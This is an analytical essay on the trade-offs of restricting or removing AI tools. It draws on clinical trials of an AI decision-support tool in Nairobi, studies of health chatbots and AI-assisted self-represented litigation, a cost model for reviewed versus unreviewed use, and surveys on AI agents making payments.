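A hospital that cannot rely on its doctors to catch a diagnostic system's errors could stop using the system. Opponents of restriction would say that the decision should depend on what patients get instead. Removal does little harm if the alternative is a specialist with enough time for each patient. But if it is a hurried junior clinician, a month's wait or no appointment, patients may do better with a system that sometimes makes things up. On this view, judging the system requires measuring the errors and delays of the alternative as well as the system's own error rate.

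The harm from removing a system is also harder to see than the harm from using it. An invented drug dose leaves a record and perhaps an injured patient who complains. If a clinic switches off a tool that would have caught a missed diagnosis, the patient never finds out. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect. One story cannot show how often this happens, but researchers have also tested the tool in a randomised trial.

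### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Without the tool, a patient would see the same clinical officer with no second opinion.

The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's electronic record while the clinician types. A green light means it has found no problem, and a yellow light means there is advice she can open. A red light brings up a warning she must read before continuing, but she still makes every decision herself.

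*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one avoided for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

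Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a team that included outside researchers, then ran the randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large average effect in either direction is therefore unlikely.

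The tool raised the clinicians' odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and of recording an appropriate treatment plan, by about 70% each. The model cost $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

Reviewers attributed no serious harm in the trial to the tool, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Experts examined 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

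An earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, had more visible faults. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of the responses. In one response, the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, though the clinician had written nothing about hydration.

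The physicians judged 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of those cases. In 118 cases, the tool mitigated a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. The tool therefore probably did more good than harm, but these counts don't distinguish trivial risks from deadly ones.

Without AI Consult, Penda's patients would have had worse records, worse treatment plans and slightly more expensive prescriptions, but they would probably have been about as likely to recover within two weeks. The case against removing the tool is therefore weaker than Njeri's story suggests, though it costs only four cents a patient, so even a small benefit would make it worth keeping.

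### Health questions from the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A wrong answer at that point can keep someone from seeing a doctor who would have corrected it.

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an agent that discusses symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. For 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from their own clinician, a panel of physicians compared the agent's list with lists that other clinicians had made from the same conversation. The agent's list was more likely to contain the right diagnosis (odds ratio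 2.56). The comparison gave the agent an advantage, because the clinicians could only read the conversation, not question or examine the patients. The agent also missed the reported diagnosis in more than a fifth of cases, even with five guesses.

Two more trials measured outcomes other than diagnosis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared two agents for preparing a doctor's visit with a plainer chatbot. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and know what to ask, and clinicians rated all three about equally safe. Every participant had some AI help, so the study doesn't show what people would lose if it were removed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared patients who talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist with patients who didn't,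 2,069 in all. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists also rated the coordination of care about twice as highly for patients who had used the chatbot. Where waits for a specialist are long, the time saved could help patients who are still waiting.

Results were worse when members of the public had to lead the conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. When the models were given the scenarios directly, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of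 naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without them. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Some failures came from users who left out symptoms, and others came from the models. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In this experiment, the participants would have lost nothing without the models, and some would have done better. However, the models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining an illness.

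The most widely reported harm concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases.

The 52% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about the same four cases. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. When they ran those cases on six other models, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% when they could answer freely. But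 all the free answers that failed told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that its advice was urgent enough. How much people with these symptoms would lose if a chatbot were removed depends on what they would do without it, which neither study measured.

### People without a lawyer

The argument that some help is better than none is strongest in law, where many people have no other help. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, puts much of the blame on court procedures "built by lawyers for lawyers" (Stanford University (2026)). But nobody seems to have completed a randomised trial of AI legal help for people who represent themselves. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi (2026)) is a registered trial with tenants in Los Angeles that will measure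 how many respond to the eviction claim, how many lose by default and how many find a lawyer. Trials of legal chatbots would need to measure the same outcomes.

Court records show that more people are suing without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found a rise of 6.6 percentage points by 2025 relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 after allowing for the earlier trend.

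Most of the new plaintiffs do not seem to have replaced a lawyer with AI, and many might never have gone to court without it. By Cohen-Sasson's count, cases without a lawyer rose by 54.7%, while cases with one fell by only 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

It is unclear whether going to court did them any good. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style suggested that AI had helped to write them. The flagged complaints contained more citations, which made them look more professional, but they did not win more often. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others. AI may have made the complaints worse or encouraged people with weak claims to sue, and it is impossible to tell which from the records.

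Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a similar study, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). The response calls AI-detection software a suspect method and objects to blaming people for using "the one resource they can afford". The second objection is fair, but an affordable resource may not be useful. A plaintiff who loses has spent time and money, and a final judgment can prevent her from bringing the same claim again with better help.

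### The balance for a single task

A company has to decide about one task at a time. The formula from Zou and colleagues gives the cost of people and the cost of errors as two totals. Splitting those totals into parts makes it possible to compare unreviewed use, reviewed use and removal:

Unreviewed use = B − p(1 − d)L

Reviewed use = B − c − (1 − h)p(1 − d)L

Removal = 0

The company saves B each time the system does the task instead of a person. The system makes p more errors per task than the person would, existing checks catch a share d of them, and each uncaught error costs L. Unreviewed use is therefore worth B minus the average loss from errors that get past the checks. A reviewer costs c per task and catches a share h of the errors those checks miss. Removal is worth 0 because the other two options are measured against it.

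Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves $4 per payment and makes one extra error per 1,000 payments. Existing checks catch 60% of these errors. A reviewer costs $2 per payment and catches 90% of the errors they miss.

| Loss from one uncaught error | Unreviewed use | Reviewed use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.60 | $1.96 | Unreviewed use |
| $20,000 | −$4.00 | $1.20 | Reviewed use |
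| $100,000 | −$36.00 | −$2.00 | Removal |

Review is worth adding once the losses it prevents exceed its cost, which happens above L = c/(hp(1 − d)), or about $5,556. Removal becomes the best option once using the system loses money even with review, which happens above L = (B − c)/((1 − h)p(1 − d)), or $50,000.

If the reviewer catches only half of the remaining errors, review becomes worth its cost at $10,000, but reviewed use also starts to lose money at that point. The middle range therefore disappears, and the company should go straight from unreviewed use to removal. In general, review is the best choice at some level of loss only if h is greater than c/B. If a reviewer's time costs half the saving, she has to catch more than half of the errors that reach her. The doctors and lawyers who missed planted or invented errors suggest that many reviewers would catch too few.

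Zhang and colleagues model how clients decide whether their law firm may use AI with a similar rule. A client permits it on matters worth up to b/ρ, where b is the expected benefit and ρ is the expected loss per dollar at stake. With the numbers above, that limit would be $4/0.0004, or $10,000, the point at which unreviewed use stops being worthwhile. Their model has no reviewer, so the client prohibits AI on any matter above the limit.

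When nobody else would do the task, B becomes the full value of the help, and p becomes the system's whole error rate. If B were $40 and the other numbers stayed the same, review would still become worthwhile at a loss of $5,556, but removal would not be best until the loss reached $950,000. The lack of an alternative is therefore a good argument against removal, but not against review.

The other change occurs when the system makes fewer errors than the person it replaces. Then p is negative, and a larger loss makes the system more valuable. Removing it from high-stakes tasks would be the wrong policy, provided its errors were no worse or harder to catch than a person's. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians using AI Consult made fewer errors, but this is limited evidence because the study compared clinicians with and without the tool, not the tool alone with a clinician.

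### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that errors occur separately. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year and an uncaught error costs $5,000. Skipping review saves $40,000 and loses $20,000 to an average of four uncaught errors, so unreviewed use looks sensible. If the same average instead comes from a 1% chance each year that a faulty update misdirects 400 payments at once, the formula gives the same answer. But a company that cannot survive a $2 million loss should not use the system without review.

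Errors that get past the existing checks are likely to be the most plausible ones, so a reviewer who catches 90% of all errors may catch far fewer of those that reach her. The company therefore has to measure h on errors that its checks have already missed.

The formula also ignores the good output that reviewers reject. In the Penda trial, experts examined 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A reviewer like this subtracts part of B as well as c.

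Some harms have no sensible value for L. A health service can put a price on a patient's life for budgeting, but it cannot compensate her for losing it, and she may never have agreed to the risk. The formula can still help compare systems in such a case, but it cannot justify letting one person bear a fatal risk because many others save a few dollars.

The loss may also fall on someone who has no say in the decision. If the company in the example bears only a tenth of each loss and its customers bear the rest, it does best financially with unreviewed use when each loss is up to about $55,556, and with removal only when each loss exceeds $500,000. When customers' losses are counted too, the limits are still $5,556 and $50,000. Banks' terms that charge customers for agents' mistakes similarly give the developers of those agents less financial reason to restrict them.

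The answer depends heavily on the extra error rate, p, which few companies know. If p were 1% instead of 0.1%, review would start to pay at $556 and removal at $5,000.

### What people do when a tool is restricted

Removal is worth 0 in the formula only if people go back to the old way of doing the task. They may instead turn to another AI system that no one has restricted or tested. A finance clerk whose company has stopped using its agent for invoices can photograph an invoice and ask a chatbot on her own phone to read out the account number. If the chatbot invents the number, the company faces the same error as before and has no log of where it came from. Checking every account number against the supplier register would still catch the error.

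Some bank customers have already bypassed their banks by giving AI agents their login details. International Business Times reports that banks are now planning how to secure accounts, or restore customers' access to them, after an incident involving AI. These cases show that some people will take a dangerous option when they have no safe one, but not that restrictions led them to share passwords, because some customers were doing so before the banks announced their blocks.

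Whether a restriction lowers risk or moves it elsewhere depends on how many people switch and how much riskier their alternative is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 customers use an approved agent and lose an average of $10 a year each, or $1,000 in total. If the bank withdraws the agent and ten of them give their passwords to an outside agent, losing an average of $60 each, the total falls to $600. If twenty do, it rises to $1,200.

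By this reasoning, the banks' present policy probably lowers risk. They are blocking the dangerous password route, and read-only connections give customers a safer way to get some of what they wanted. The policy would work less well if agents became better at passing for their owners, because banks would then find it hard to stop the people who switched.

Bans on therapy chatbots are more likely to move the risk, because people who lose a specialised product can still turn to a general-purpose chatbot. SymptomAI gives a reason to worry about this, although it covered physical as well as mental symptoms. The four versions that interviewed participants were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let participants lead the conversation, and Breda and colleagues note that most consumer chatbots work like the participant-led version. A ban could therefore leave people with a worse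 product, unless the specialised one was itself badly made.

### How many people want agents that pay

The usefulness lost by keeping AI agents out of payments depends partly on how many people would use them. According to Visa, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant by September 2026, but only 23% trusted AI with their payments. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that half of Americans had bought something with AI's help and that 24% would let an agent shop and pay. In another PYMNTS study, over half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but just 6% would let it buy anything "on its own".

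The figures differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can trust AI with payments in general and still want to see each one. Letting an agent "shop and pay" may include the user approving the order, while a purchase "on its own" rules that out. The surveys also used different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

The gap between 24% and 6% is too large to dismiss in this way. If the two surveys are roughly comparable, about three-quarters of the people who would let an agent shop and pay want to keep some control over the purchase. An approval step or a signed mandate would inconvenience these people little, because they would ask for one anyway. Full exclusion would be a greater burden because it would also block purchases they would have approved.

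Most consumers lose nothing yet when AI agents are excluded from making payments, because they would not let an agent pay even if their bank allowed it. Many shops could not serve such an agent either, as only 12% of merchants told PYMNTS that they were truly ready for purchases by agents. The losses fall on a minority and are probably highest for people with large idle balances, who miss out on interest every day that nobody moves the money.

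Today's low demand is a poor guide to how much usefulness restrictions will sacrifice in later years, because it results partly from the same unsettled questions that led banks to restrict agents. In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published principles for purchases by agents. They wrote that consumers fear an agent will buy the wrong thing or overspend, and do not know who would protect them if it did. If banks and developers settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, more people would probably want to use one, and keeping agents out would then sacrifice more usefulness than it does now.
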